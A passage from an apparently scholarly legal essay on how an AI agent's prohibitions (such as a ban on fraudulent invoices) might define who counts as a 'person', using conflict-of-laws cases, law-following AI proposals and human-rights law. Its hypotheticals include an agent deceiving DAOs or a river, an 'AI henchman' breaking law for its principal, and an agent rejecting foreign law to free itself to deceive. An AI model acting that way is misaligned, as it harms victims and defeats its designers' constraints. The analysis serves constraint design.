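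India's government paid for the lawyers on the other side but had no claim of its own, because no Indian statute gave it ownership of the statue. The state of Tamil Nadu, the temple, and the temple's official custodian might have had one. Later the Indian side added the god Siva as a claimant, embodied in a stone lingam (his emblem) that had stood in the temple. An antiquities dealer told a newspaper that future buyers would risk being sued by Siva.

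The trial judge, Mr Justice Kennedy, heard evidence from smugglers, art historians and metallurgists, and concluded that the London statue was the one from Pathur. On the account of Indian law that he followed, a god cannot be a legal person, but an idol stands for the pious purpose of whoever founded the temple, and the law treats that purpose as an owner. Davis points out that this doctrine is partly British, since colonial judges and Indian jurists built it from Sanskrit legal texts and Roman law. In 1988 Kennedy held that the temple, the god in its lingam and the state of Tamil Nadu each had a better claim than the company, although Borden had bought the statue in good faith.

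On appeal, the company argued that the United Kingdom was a Christian kingdom in which foreign gods could not sue. This argument failed. *British Courts Free Siva Icon* (Hinduism Today, 1991) quotes Kennedy's answer to it at the trial, where he pointed out that English courts let Hindus swear oaths by their own supreme being. The more serious difficulty was that English law gave legal personality only to human beings and groups of them, such as corporations, so a temple in England could not have sued. In *Bumper Development Corporation Ltd v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*, Lord Justice Purchas acknowledged how hard it was to admit as a litigant what was, on one view, "little more than a pile of stones". The court nevertheless dismissed the appeal in February 1991, because Indian law recognized the Pathur temple as a legal person and comity required an English court to respect that.

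The appeal ruling concerns the temple, so it is narrower than the magazine's report that the deity could now sue in Britain. It is still the best precedent for applying the creation rule to unfamiliar entities, because the court accepted a kind of person that English law would have refused to create. If a ruin can sue in London because Indian law treats it as a person, there is a good argument that a New Zealand river or a Marshall Islands DAO can too. However, the temple sued to recover stolen property, and English law already protected owners against theft, so Indian law did not impose a new kind of duty on any English defendant.

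English courts treat foreign law as a question of fact, which the parties have to prove through experts. A judge may choose between experts who disagree, but may not reject uncontradicted expert evidence unless it is patently absurd. The temple could draw on decades of Indian case law, while an entity that a legislature created last year would have less evidence to offer.

### The hippopotamus order

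In the 1980s the Colombian drug trafficker Pablo Escobar bought four hippopotamuses for a private zoo. About a hundred of their descendants were living along the Magdalena River by 2020, when a Colombian lawyer sued in their name to stop the government from killing them. The lawyer wanted them sterilized instead and sought testimony from two experts on wildlife contraception who lived in Ohio. An American statute lets any "interested person" in a foreign lawsuit ask a federal court for permission to question witnesses in the United States. On October 15, 2021, a federal court in Ohio granted such a request made on behalf of the hippopotamuses.

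The Animal Legal Defense Fund, the campaign group whose lawyer had filed the request, announced the result in *Animals Recognized as Legal Persons for the First Time in U.S. Court* (2021), and at least 19 news reports repeated the claim. In *Hippos Are Legally People?* (2021), the law firm Duane Morris looked up the court file and found that nobody had opposed the request and that the case had begun and ended in one day. The judge had signed the order as the applicants' lawyers drafted it, without making any findings.

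The court allowed the lawyers to take testimony from two people. It did not decide that a hippopotamus is a person under American law, and the lawyers had not asked it to. They had argued that the animals were parties to a Colombian lawsuit and that a party is an interested person under the statute, even if American law did not regard the animals as persons for other purposes. As Duane Morris notes, the general definition of "person" in federal statutes mentions companies and individuals but not animals, and a federal appeals court had already refused to treat a tiger as an "individual" under the Freedom of Information Act.

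The lawyer Ted Folkman finds the campaign for animal personhood absurd but doubts that the order was wrong. In Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day*, he compares the animals to a trust. Under American law a trust generally cannot sue, so the trustee must sue instead. Another country might let the trust itself sue, and Folkman thinks an American court that refused to help for that reason would be making too much of a historical quirk. He leaves open whether extending this reasoning to hippopotamuses would go too far.

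The reasoning resembles that in *Bumper*, but in Ohio nobody tested the claim about foreign law. The Animal Legal Defense Fund said that animals could bring lawsuits in Colombia. But Colombia's Constitutional Court had rejected a habeas corpus petition for a bear named Chucho in January 2020. That ruling concerned a different procedure and did not decide the hippopotamuses' case, but an opponent would surely have raised it. A court that defers to home law can go wrong because one side's lawyers describe that law too favourably.

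### The real seat theory

Several continental European countries traditionally applied the law of the place where a company's managers actually ran it. Under this real seat theory, a company managed from Düsseldorf has to satisfy German law, wherever it was registered. A serious argument for the theory is that founders could otherwise register abroad to avoid rules that protect local creditors and employees. Germany, for example, requires a minimum amount of capital from limited companies and gives employees of large companies seats on the supervisory board. The consequences of how a company is run also fall mainly on the state where it does business, and the company may have little more than a mailbox and a certificate in the state where it is registered.

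This could leave a company unable to sue, as happened to Überseering, a Dutch limited company that owned a site in Düsseldorf. In 1992 it hired a German firm to supervise the refurbishment of a garage and a motel there, and it later complained that the paintwork was defective. By the time it sued, two residents of Düsseldorf had bought all its shares. The German courts held that the company had moved its actual seat to Germany when its owners changed. Because it had not reincorporated under German law, it had no legal capacity there and could not sue.

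Germany's Federal Court of Justice referred the case to the European Court of Justice, which ruled against the German position in November 2002. EU law lets companies formed in one member state establish themselves in another. Germany argued that its rule protected creditors, employees and minority shareholders. The European court accepted that such aims could justify some restrictions, but not a refusal to recognize that a validly formed company existed. Germany had to accept the legal capacity that Überseering had under Dutch law.

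The ruling did not help companies from outside the EU and the wider European Economic Area, such as Swiss ones. In the *Trabrennbahn* case, a company registered in Switzerland but managed from Germany sued over a lease. The German government had proposed a bill to adopt the incorporation theory for all companies, but parliament had not passed it. In October 2008 the Federal Court of Justice declined to make the change itself and applied the real seat theory to the Swiss company.

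The court still let the company sue, treating it as a German partnership, which can own property and go to court. It had done the same with a Jersey company in July 2002. But the company's members lost their limited liability. Taney had warned in 1839 that looking through a corporation to its members would make them liable as partners, and this is roughly what happens in Germany to the members of a foreign company that fails the real seat test.

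This has narrowed the gap between the theories. In the 1990s they could lead to different conclusions about whether there was anyone who could be wronged. Since 2002, German courts using the real seat theory have usually found a legal person of some kind, and the dispute is about what kind it is and who pays its debts. A company with a single member cannot become a partnership, so German courts treat the member as the owner of the business. A constraint against taking money by deception would protect somebody in each of these cases.

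England, the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland follow the incorporation theory, and Belgium adopted it in 2019. Germany and Austria keep the real seat theory for companies from outside the European Economic Area, unless a treaty provides otherwise, as a 1954 treaty does for American companies in Germany. British companies managed from Germany lost the benefit of *Überseering* through Brexit, and a Munich court applied the real seat theory to one of them in 2021.

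### Extending the rule to AI constraints

No author has defended the incorporation theory as a rule for AI constraints, so the case for it rests on analogy. Much of the analogy holds, because an AI agent that sells to customers in thirty countries benefits from a single answer about each of them and can consult a register faster than a clerk could. The real seat theory would suit the agent badly. It would have to find out where a company's managers actually work, which the company may not publish, and a sale of shares could suddenly change the result. A DAO whose members vote from several continents may have no real seat at all.

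The analogy is weaker for the protection a recognized entity receives. Courts usually decide that under a law other than home law, but an AI constraint has to determine it too. The Mar Menor, for instance, is a legal person that may be unable to own money. A more exact version of the creation rule would depend on whether home law lets the entity hold the particular thing the constraint protects. This change would make no difference for most companies.

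The creation rule lets a home state decide who is a person, but not what foreign agents owe that person. Suppose a country made an AI system a legal person and gave it a right to free electricity. A foreign agent prohibited from defrauding any person could not defraud that system, but it would not have to supply the electricity, because the prohibition contains no such duty. This follows Taney's view that a home state can create a corporation but cannot grant it privileges abroad. The home state's power is less limited under a constraint such as "never harm a person", which might cover nearly everything that could happen to the new person.

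Under the public policy exception, a court can refuse to apply a foreign rule that offends the basic principles of its own legal system. Taney reserved this power for the states. An AI constraint would have no such exception unless its designer added one. Letting the agent decide when to apply it would be risky, because the agent could reject the foreign law that makes an entity a person and so free itself to deceive that entity. A designer who wanted the exception could write a short list of excluded cases in advance and leave the agent no discretion. Omitting the exception would do little harm where the constraint only forbids fraud, as the agent would merely be honest with a few entities that some court might not recognize as persons. It would do more harm if the agent has to weigh one person's interests against another's.

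Rivers have no place of registration. Where one statute covers a whole river, as in New Zealand, it is easy to tell which legal system created the legal person. A court decision can also create one, but then the agent has to search case law instead of a register. The harder problem is that a river exists before any law does. Registering a company creates something new, in which no other state has a prior interest. But if the Marshall Islands passed an act declaring the Rhine a legal person, the creation rule as written would apparently accept it, since the Marshall Islands would have created that person. For natural objects, the rule needs a further condition that only a state in which the object lies can make it a legal person, and only for the part within that state's territory. *Bumper* is consistent with this, because the temple stood in India.

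For human beings, who have no creating law, some legal systems use nationality. Germany's introductory act to its civil code says that a person's legal capacity depends on the law of the state to which the person belongs. In ordinary cases this is harmless, since every modern state treats its nationals as persons and German courts can invoke public policy against one that doesn't. If an AI constraint used the same rule without such an exception, a government could strip its own nationals of protection by passing a law. In 1941 Nazi Germany took citizenship and property from Jews who had left the country. Under a nationality rule, their protection would have depended either on the law of the state that had robbed them or on no state's law.

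The Refugee Convention of 1951 avoids this problem for refugees by deciding their personal status under the law of the country where they have their domicile or, if they have none, their residence. This works well for questions such as whether a marriage is valid. But if the same rule decided whether an AI agent may cheat someone, the answer would still depend on a government. The mixed rule is safer because it protects x if x is a human being or if the law that created x counts it as a person at time t (x ∈ P(C(x),t)). The designer has to accept that the protection for human beings doesn't come from the incorporation theory.

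### The four victims of the false invoices

The Marshall Islands DAO is the easiest case. The agent finds the DAO's certificate in the register, and under Marshall Islands law the DAO is a person that can own money, so the false invoice breaks the constraint. The result would be the same under a different theory. If the DAO's members ran it from Berlin, a German court might well treat it as a partnership, but the money would still have an owner. The members would have reason to worry about their liability, but the agent would still be prohibited from deceiving them.

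The Whanganui River also qualifies, because it lies wholly within the country that made it a person and can own property there. Utah's ban on recognizing such persons resembles the declaration that Taney thought a state could make at any time, and it would bind a Utah court deciding whether to hear the river's lawsuit. But under the creation rule, only New Zealand's law matters, so the agent could not rely on the ban even if it ran on a server in Salt Lake City.

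Under the mixed rule, the refugee belongs to the class as a human being, even without papers. The unregistered DAO is harder to place. Switzerland follows the incorporation theory but has a fallback for organizations of this kind. A company falls under the law by which it organized itself if it meets that law's requirements, and otherwise under the law of its real seat, the place where its managers actually run it. The fallback does not work for this DAO, because its members live in six countries and nobody manages it from any one of them. The argument that saved the Arab Monetary Fund does not work either. Lord Templeman could ignore the number of states behind the fund because they all agreed that it existed, but the legal systems with a claim to this DAO may disagree about whether it exists.

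The constraint could still protect the money through the members, whatever the group's eventual legal status. This works less well if some members are themselves unregistered DAOs, since the agent would have to repeat the question for each of them until it reached a registered organization or a human being.

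## Following the law that governs the AI's own conduct

Under the conduct rule, "person" has the meaning given by the law that the AI system must obey when it acts. If California law applies to an invoice, it also determines who can be the victim of a false one. California's Penal Code makes it theft to defraud "any other person" of money, and another section defines "person" to include a corporation as well as a human being. The same legislature wrote the prohibition and the definition, and the same courts interpret both. Under the creation rule, the two can come from different countries whose lawmakers never considered how they fit together.

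This match also matters to whoever is legally responsible for the agent. If someone sues the German firm in the running example, the court will use the law that applies to the invoices to decide whether they wronged anybody. An agent that took its list of persons from another source could obey its constraint and still leave the firm liable for fraud.

The conduct rule extends a broader proposal called law-following AI, under which developers would design AI agents to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means. No author has proposed using the rule to define whom an AI system's prohibitions protect.

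### The case for law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes this proposal mainly for high-stakes settings such as government. A law-following agent is loyal to its principal, the person or organization it works for, but only within the law. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that serves its principal.

Their argument for law starts from the alternative, letting developers choose the agent's values. In early 2024, Google's image generator Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers of 1943, and refused to draw white couples while drawing couples of other races. Many people concluded that the company's employees had built their own politics into the product. O'Keefe and colleagues think that law is more legitimate than a developer's values, at least in a republic, because a bill needs the approval of bodies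 with different electorates and courts can review the result. People also largely agree that the law is found in constitutions, statutes, regulations and decided cases. Courts can settle disputes about what it means with authority, and ethics has no such procedure.

The same arguments apply to deciding who counts as a person. Voters disagree about whether a frozen embryo or a lake is one, and a developer who wrote its own list would have to take a side on behalf of every customer. Anyone can look up a statute, and court rulings, unlike definitions in a company's internal document, can be appealed. When a court in Uttarakhand declared the Ganges a legal person, a higher court could suspend the order.

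O'Keefe and colleagues leave open which laws an agent should follow. They care much more about agents obeying the Constitution and laws against murder than laws against jaywalking, and they suspect that obeying every law would be too burdensome. Their examples are nearly all American, and none of the ten questions in their research agenda mentions the choice between countries' laws.

They do suggest that an agent in doubt could predict how a court would decide. American federal judges do this when they must apply state law on a point the state's courts have not settled. They make an "Erie guess", named after a 1938 case, about what the state's highest court would hold. The guess may not rest on improper grounds, such as knowledge that one of the judges takes bribes. Under the conduct rule, however, an agent must first know which court to predict, and a court in Munich and a court in San Francisco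 may disagree about whether an unregistered DAO is a person.

It is also unclear how an AI agent can break the law at all. As O'Keefe (2025) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, the law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. One solution is to adopt the fiction that an agent breaks the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. O'Keefe prefers that legislatures impose real duties on AI agents, without giving them rights, because agents may soon act in ways that no human could, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once.

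Until legislatures do so, the conduct rule depends on the fiction. If only real duties counted, no law would yet govern the agent's conduct as such, and G(a) would have no value. The fiction works well enough for an invoice, since we can easily imagine an employee of the German firm sending it. An earlier version of *Law-Following AI* (2025) discusses a similar offence, making a false written statement to obtain property. Even if an AI agent cannot have the guilty mind the offence requires, it follows this law if it never makes a false statement when trying to get someone else's property, and for that it only needs to know who counts as "someone else".

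### SB 53, RAISE and the EU code of practice

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies on the same fiction when it lists conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. The provision concerns models that act without meaningful human oversight, and its list includes theft by false pretense, which is what the false invoices would amount to. However, it covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Kolt and colleagues quote matching language from New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. They see some support for law-following design in both statutes but regret that it lacks broader institutional backing.

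That support is limited. The two acts require developers to assess and report on such risks, but they do not require a model to obey the law of theft.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to describing a law-following model. According to the earlier version of the O'Keefe article, the code's second draft listed "lawlessness" among the tendencies that can make a model dangerous, and defined it partly as acting without reasonable regard to "the legally protected interests of affected persons". The final code of July 2025 keeps lawlessness in its appendix, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* by the law firm BCLP.

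The draft's definition depends on the legal position of the people whom the model affects, which suits the conduct rule well, but it does not tie "persons" to any country's law. Under the accident-reporting rules in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer has ten days to report that its model was involved in a person's death and fifteen to report serious harm to property, and must describe "the victim or affected group". A developer could therefore report a loss suffered by an unregistered DAO without first deciding whether the DAO is a person.

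### Which law governs the act

Kolt and colleagues put the choice of jurisdiction first in their list of design decisions, ahead of which areas of law the system should obey and how it should interpret them. An agent could work out the applicable jurisdiction from location data, information about its user or deployer, or contracts that name a legal system. Kolt and colleagues also want developers to disclose which jurisdiction they chose.

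To see how the choice of law matters, suppose the agent in the running example runs on a server in Utah and the employee using it works in the German firm's London office. The table shows whether each law, including any rules for recognizing foreign entities, would probably treat the two DAOs and the Whanganui River as persons.

| Connecting factor | Law | Marshall Islands DAO | Unregistered DAO | Whanganui River |
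|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | California | Yes | Probably, as a partnership or association | Unsettled |
| Deployer | Germany | Yes, though perhaps as a partnership | Unclear | Probably |
| User | England | Yes | No, but its members are persons | Probably, by analogy with the temple in *Bumper* |
| Server | Utah | Yes | Probably, if it is a partnership | Disputed, because of Utah's ban |
| Place of harm | Differs for each victim | Yes | Depends on the country | Yes, under New Zealand law |

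The refugee is a person under every law in the table, so the conduct rule, unlike the creation rule, works for people who have no creating law. The registered DAO is also a person under every law in the table. The unregistered DAO's status differs between California and England, and the river's differs between New Zealand and Utah. The difference may not matter much for the DAO, because English law would still protect the members who own the money.

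The server's location is the weakest of these factors. An operator can move a model from Utah to Ireland in minutes, and neither the firm nor its victims would notice. The place of operation, which Kolt and colleagues also list, is hard to identify. Svantesson, in *AI and Private International Law*, imagines an Italian company that develops an AI tool on servers in the United States and Singapore with staff in India and Nigeria, and remarks that only a lawyer would think the training has one location. An agent that runs in Utah, takes instructions from London and sends invoices to New Zealand likewise has no single place of operation.

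The place of harm has the best support in existing law. The EU's Rome II regulation on cross-border torts normally applies the law of the country where the direct damage occurs. American courts often weigh several contacts in fraud cases, including where the victim received the false statement and where they relied on it. But financial loss has no obvious location. Svantesson discusses an Australian dispute over a candle maker's trademark, which a former employee had registered in China. The court in New South Wales held that the company suffered its loss in Australia, because that is where an Australian company suffers any economic loss. If courts treated the Marshall Islands DAO this way, its loss would occur in the Marshall Islands, where it may have nothing but a registered agent. The place of harm would then be the place of registration, so the conduct rule would lead to the same law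 as the creation rule.

Users are the worst placed of the possible decision-makers that Kolt and colleagues name to choose among these factors, because a user who wanted to cheat a river could pick a law that does not recognize rivers. A contract between developer and deployer that names the applicable law has the same weakness, since the victim never signed it. Rome II lets parties agree on the law for a tort in some circumstances, but their agreement may not prejudice the rights of third parties. Courts normally rule only after the event, so in practice the developer has to set a default within whatever limits legislators impose. The law of the place of harm is the default that a dishonest deployer would find hardest to manipulate.

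### Characterization

An agent must identify what kind of question it faces before it can choose a connecting factor. Lawyers call this step characterization. A court applies different rules to different kinds of question, so it first has to decide whether a dispute concerns, say, a tort, a contract, ownership or the existence of a company.

Robert Maxwell, the newspaper owner, used shares that belonged to the publisher Macmillan as security for loans to his private companies. After his death, Macmillan sued the lenders in England, describing its claim as one for restitution, the return of an unjust gain, and arguing that English law applied. In 1995 the English Court of Appeal held that judges should classify the particular issue in dispute rather than the claim as a whole. The issue here was who had the better title to shares in a New York company, so the court applied New York law.

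The false application to the Whanganui River's fund can be divided up in the same way:

1. Is the river a legal person? This is a question of status, and most courts would look to New Zealand, where the river became one.
2. Does the money belong to the river? This is a question of property, which depends on the law of the place where the account is, presumably New Zealand again.
3. Does a false application wrong the owner? This is a question of tort, and under the usual rule the place of the harm supplies the answer.
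4. Can the river sue in Salt Lake City? This is a question of procedure, and Utah applies its own law to it.

Utah's ban on recognizing personhood for bodies of water is most relevant to the fourth question. If an agent treated the whole problem as procedural, it would conclude that the river is not a person and that the agent may send the application. If it took the issues one at a time, it would find a victim at the first step, and the ban would affect only where that victim can sue.

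Courts usually classify issues by the categories of their own legal system, so two courts may classify the same issue differently. An AI agent has no court of its own, so its designer has to tell it which legal system's categories to use or write the classification into the constraint.

### Renvoi

Once the agent has picked a foreign law, that law may refer the question to another country's law, because a country's law includes its rules on conflict of laws as well as its rules on fraud and companies. A court faced with such a reference has to decide whether to follow it. Lawyers call the reference renvoi, from the French for "sending back".

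In 1991 an Australian woman, Barbara Neilson, fell down the stairs of a flat in Wuhan that her husband's employer, an Australian company, had provided. She sued the company in Western Australia almost six years later. Australian courts apply the law of the place of the injury, and Chinese law gave her only one year to sue. But Chinese law also allowed a court to apply the law of the parties' home country if they shared one. In 2005 Australia's High Court held that "Chinese law" included this provision, so Australian law applied and she won.

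Renvoi can change the result for a DAO. Suppose the members of the Marshall Islands DAO run it from Zurich, and a German court has to decide whether it exists. The real seat theory directs the court to Swiss law, because the managers are in Switzerland. Switzerland follows the incorporation theory, so Swiss law refers the question to the law of the Marshall Islands. German law accepts such references, so the German court recognizes the DAO as the LLC its founders registered.

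References can also loop if country A applies all of country B's law, including its conflict rules, and country B does the same with country A's. A human judge would notice and stop. When foreign law refers back to Germany, German legislation ends the loop by applying Germany's ordinary rules without its conflict rules. Rome II avoids the problem for torts by ignoring the foreign country's conflict rules. An AI constraint should contain a similar cut-off, such as a rule that the agent ignores renvoi when deciding who wronged whom and follows it only when deciding whether an organization exists.

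### The incidental question

Courts rarely consider personhood by itself. In the running example, the main question is whether the agent took money by deception. Deciding that raises what lawyers call an incidental question, whether the victim is a person. This is difficult because two sets of conflict rules could apply to the incidental question, those of the court hearing the case and those of the country whose law governs the main question.

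The Supreme Court of Canada faced this choice in *Schwebel v. Ungar* (1964). A Jewish couple from Hungary divorced under religious law in Italy on their way to Israel. Israeli law recognized the divorce, but Hungarian law did not. The woman settled in Israel and later married another man in Toronto, who asked a court to annul the marriage. The main question was whether she had been free to marry, which depended on the law of her home at the time, Israel. The incidental question was whether she was divorced. Canada's own rule on divorces would have applied Hungarian law, under which she was still married. The court followed Israeli law on both questions and upheld her second marriage.

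In the running example, the choice matters most for the river. Suppose a court in Utah accepts that New Zealand law governs the false application. If the court uses Utah's rules for the incidental question, the ban may prevent it from finding that there was a victim. If it uses New Zealand's rules, the river is a person and the application defrauded the river.

Courts and scholars have not settled on one approach. For an AI constraint, the purpose of the conduct rule favours the second approach, because the rule is meant to have one legal system define both the wrong and who can be its victim. Using Utah law for one and New Zealand law for the other would give up that advantage to keep Utah's courts consistent with each other, which an agent selling in thirty countries has little reason to value.

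### How the conduct rule leads back to the law of incorporation

The set P(J,t), the persons under legal system J at time t, has to include the foreign entities that J recognizes as well as the entities that J's own rules create. Otherwise every foreign company would fall outside the set, and the prohibitions of an agent acting under German law would allow it to defraud a Delaware corporation. No modern legal system excludes all foreign companies in this way. Whether a legal system recognizes a foreign company usually depends on the law under which the company was formed.

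Legislators have written this division into the rules. Rome II and the EU's regulation on contracts both leave matters such as the creation and legal capacity of companies to other rules. The English Court of Appeal took the same approach in *Haugesund Kommune v Depfa ACS Bank* (2010), a case about contracts between two Norwegian municipalities and an Irish bank. English law governed the contracts, but the court used Norwegian law to decide whether the municipalities had the capacity to make them, and found that they did not. It then applied English law to the consequences, holding that the contracts were void and the municipalities had to repay the money.

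If the law governing the agent's conduct follows the incorporation theory, it treats an ordinary registered company as a person at any given time if and only if the law under which the company was created does. The conduct rule then protects the same companies as the creation rule, though it requires an extra step. A designer who expects the agent to deal only with companies could choose either.

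The creation rule and the conduct rule still differ when the law governing the act does not recognize an entity that another state created, as may be the case with rivers in Utah. A creation rule with no public policy exception would still count the entity as a person. The rules also differ for unregistered groups. The creation rule is hard to apply to the unregistered DAO because it is unclear which law created it, while the conduct rule applies whatever the governing law provides for such groups, such as California's partnership law.

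The conduct rule has a further advantage with entities that own or manage property but are not persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes a Spanish category of "entities without legal personhood", which includes investment funds, pension funds and the communities of owners that run apartment buildings. These entities can have separate assets and a tax number, and people can sue them by name. English law has a similar arrangement in the authorised unit trust, a kind of investment fund.

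Suppose the agent sends a false invoice to a community of owners in Madrid. A constraint that protected only legal persons would not cover the community, and the agent would have to work out that the money belonged to the flat owners. A designer could avoid this by reading "person" as "anyone whom the governing law of fraud protects as a victim". This reading fits the conduct rule, which already directs the agent to that law, but the creation rule would need an extra clause to allow it.

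### Exporting the developer's law

If the developer's location determines which law applies, the law of a few places would determine who counts as a person for much of the world. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California. If California's legislature changed the legal status of embryos or AI systems, that could change whom an agent may deceive in Nairobi. Even the developer's location is ambiguous, since many Californian companies are incorporated in Delaware.

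The strongest argument for law-following AI gives hardly any support to applying the developer's law outside California. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is more legitimate than a company's values because the people who live under it had a say in making it. A trader in Nairobi had no more say in California's statutes than in the developer's internal rules, so this argument supports applying the law of the place where the affected people live.

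A defender of the developer's law could reply that this approach would export less of California's law than it seems to. California refers questions about foreign companies to the law of the place of incorporation, so a Kenyan company would still be a person because Kenyan law makes it one. The approach would still export California's answers about embryos, natural objects and AI systems, which have no generally accepted rule of recognition. A defender could add that states already regulate foreign AI through their markets. Svantesson notes that the EU's AI Act can apply to a company outside Europe if people in the EU use its system's output, such as sounds generated for music software. But the EU is then regulating what happens in Europe, whereas applying the developer's law would let California decide who can be wronged in Kenya.

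The place of harm is therefore the more legitimate choice, but the local government may be an autocracy. The earlier version of *Law-Following AI* raises the worry that agents which rigorously follow the law could become tools of repression under such a government. An autocracy could remove a minority from the protected class by withdrawing their legal personhood, which would permit an agent to cheat them. Kolt and colleagues hold that a well-designed AI system must not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, and suggest international human rights as a possible standard. The fix for the creation rule was to protect all human beings regardless of any statute, and it works equally well here.

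### Acts that fall under several laws

Hernandez Delgado objects that the case for law-following AI neglects legal pluralism and the potential for conflicting legal regimes. In Svantesson's examples, an email from Greece to Malta about somebody's activities in Australia involves mainly three countries' laws, but a post on an American social network may reach friends in a hundred countries and expose its author to the law of each. Svantesson calls it "hyper regulation" when the laws are too complex for anyone to comply with but there is a real risk that some state will enforce them.

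Having several legal systems govern the same act is a serious problem for an agent that must obey every rule of each, but a much smaller one for a single prohibition. Let L(a) be the set of legal systems that govern act a. The agent can treat x as protected if x ∈ P(J,t) for at least one J in L(a), meaning that at least one of those systems counts x as a person at time t. The false application to the river may fall under the laws of New Zealand, Germany, California and Utah. The agent refrains if any one of them counts the river as a person, and because none of the others requires it to deceive the river, it complies with all four by being honest.

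The method works less well when protecting one entity harms another. Suppose an agent manages a hospital's electricity during a power cut and has to choose between powering a tank of frozen embryos and powering a patient's ventilator. If the agent is prohibited from harming any person, a single applicable law that treats embryos as persons would give them equal standing with the patient, even if every other applicable law gave the patient priority. A designer who uses the method should limit it to prohibitions that the agent can always satisfy by doing nothing, such as those on fraud.

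Sometimes no country's law clearly applies to an act. The unregistered DAO's money exists as entries on a blockchain maintained by thousands of computers around the world, and its members live in six countries, so a court might be unable to say where the loss occurred. The constraint then needs a fallback, and the most practical one is the law of the deployer's country. The agent can easily identify its deployer, the German firm, and a German court can hold that firm to account.

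## A standard shared by many legal systems

The creation rule and the conduct rule each let one state decide who counts as a person. A government could therefore remove a minority from the protected class, and California's legislature could decide whom an agent may deceive in Nairobi. A designer who objects to this can define the class by a standard that many legal systems share, so that no state can change it alone. Treaties already contain such a standard for human beings, and states have been trying to write one for organizations since the 1950s.

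### Recognition everywhere

Article 6 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to recognition everywhere as a person before the law. The Declaration is not a treaty, but article 16 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) states the same right in almost the same words and binds the more than 170 states that have joined. Under article 4 of the covenant, a state may suspend some rights, such as freedom of assembly, in a public emergency, but it may not suspend the right to recognition as a person.

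The word "everywhere" makes the article work like a conflict-of-laws rule. A court dealing with a foreigner does not have to find out whether their home state counts them as a person, because it must treat them as one either way.

The article protects the capacity to hold rights, but a state may still require a guardian to sign a child's contracts. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, said in 2000 that article 16 forbids states from restricting a woman's capacity to own property because she is married. In 2007 it found that Algeria had violated the article by making people disappear. The authorities had seized them and blocked their relatives' attempts to find them through the courts, which put the victims outside the law's protection.

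The covenant binds states and contains no rule about false invoices. An AI constraint would use only the covenant's principle that everyone is a person. The prohibition on deceiving people would still come from the constraint.

### Slavery and the border

Before states accepted this principle, a person's legal status could change when they travelled to another country. Charles Stewart, a customs official, bought James Somerset as a slave in Virginia and brought him to England in 1769. Somerset left two years later, and Stewart had him seized and put on a ship bound for Jamaica, where the captain was to sell him. In *Somerset v. Stewart* (1772), Lord Mansfield ordered Somerset's release. Virginia law treated Somerset as property, but Mansfield called slavery "so odious, that nothing can be suffered to support it, but positive law", and he found no English law that let a master remove a slave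 from the country by force.

The protection did not necessarily last. Grace Jones, a domestic slave from Antigua, spent about a year in England with her owner and then returned to the island. In 1827 another English judge, Lord Stowell, held that she was a slave again once she was back.

In November 1852 Jonathan and Juliet Lemmon of Virginia stopped in New York City with eight slaves to catch a steamer on their way to Texas. New York had once let visitors keep slaves in the state for up to nine months, but the legislature repealed that exemption in 1841, so a judge freed all eight. The state's highest court upheld the decision in *Lemmon v. New York* (1860) by five votes to three.

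An army surgeon took Dred Scott from Missouri to Illinois, whose constitution prohibited slavery, and then to a territory where Congress had prohibited it. Scott lived on free soil for years before returning to Missouri. For decades Missouri's courts had held that a slave whose owner took him to live in a free state became permanently free. In 1852 the state's supreme court abandoned that rule in Scott's case, reasoning that Missouri could decide how much comity it owed to other states. Scott then sued in federal court. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the US Supreme Court held that Black Americans descended from slaves could not be US citizens, so Scott had no right to sue in federal court. Chief Justice Taney, who 18 years earlier had let a Georgia bank enforce its contracts in Alabama, wrote the main opinion.

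If AI agents had existed then, a creation rule based on nationality or origin could have let an agent cheat Somerset in London, because he could not own anything under Virginia law. A conduct rule based on the place of harm would have protected the eight travellers in New York but not in Virginia, although they were the same people with the same belongings.

### How the public policy exception works in both directions

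Mansfield's refusal to apply Virginia law is an early example of what became the public policy exception. Modern courts rarely use it. They do not reject a foreign rule merely because it differs from local law. Under Rome II, a court may refuse to apply a foreign rule only if the result would be "manifestly incompatible" with the basic principles of its own legal system.

The British House of Lords discussed the exception in *Oppenheimer v. Cattermole* (1975), a tax case that depended on whether a Jewish refugee from Germany was still a German national. Lord Cross said that English courts should refuse to recognize the 1941 Nazi decree on Jews living abroad as law at all, though the refugee lost on other grounds.

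The exception can also protect a company. After invading and annexing Kuwait in 1990, Iraq issued a decree that dissolved Kuwait Airways and gave its property, including ten aircraft, to Iraqi Airways. Under the ordinary rules, Iraqi law decided who owned aircraft in Iraq. In 2002 the House of Lords refused to apply the decree because it seriously breached international law. The UN Security Council had also told states not to recognize the annexation. The judges therefore relied on a standard that nearly all states accepted, not only on English ideas of fairness.

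But a court can use the same power to take protection away. Missouri's judges refused to recognize the freedom Scott could have claimed under Illinois law, and Utah's ban on recognizing personhood for rivers is a modern refusal of the same general kind, though far less grave. An AI constraint could require the agent to disregard any law that denies a human being the status of a person, but give it no power to reject a law that grants that status to someone or something else.

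### Companies and the unborn

The covenant's guarantee does not extend to companies. The Human Rights Committee stated in 2004 that only individuals hold the rights in the covenant. The American Convention on Human Rights defines "person" as every human being. A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person", but national law still determines which legal persons exist.

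Human-rights law has not settled the status of the unborn either. The Universal Declaration describes human beings as "born free and equal", and in 1957 the covenant's drafters rejected a proposal to protect life from conception. The American Convention protects life "in general, from the moment of conception", yet the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in 2012 that an embryo outside the womb is not a person under that provision. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights declined to decide whether an unborn child is a person and left the question to each state. The covenant therefore does not determine whether to follow Alabama's ruling on frozen embryos or New York's older one on fetuses.

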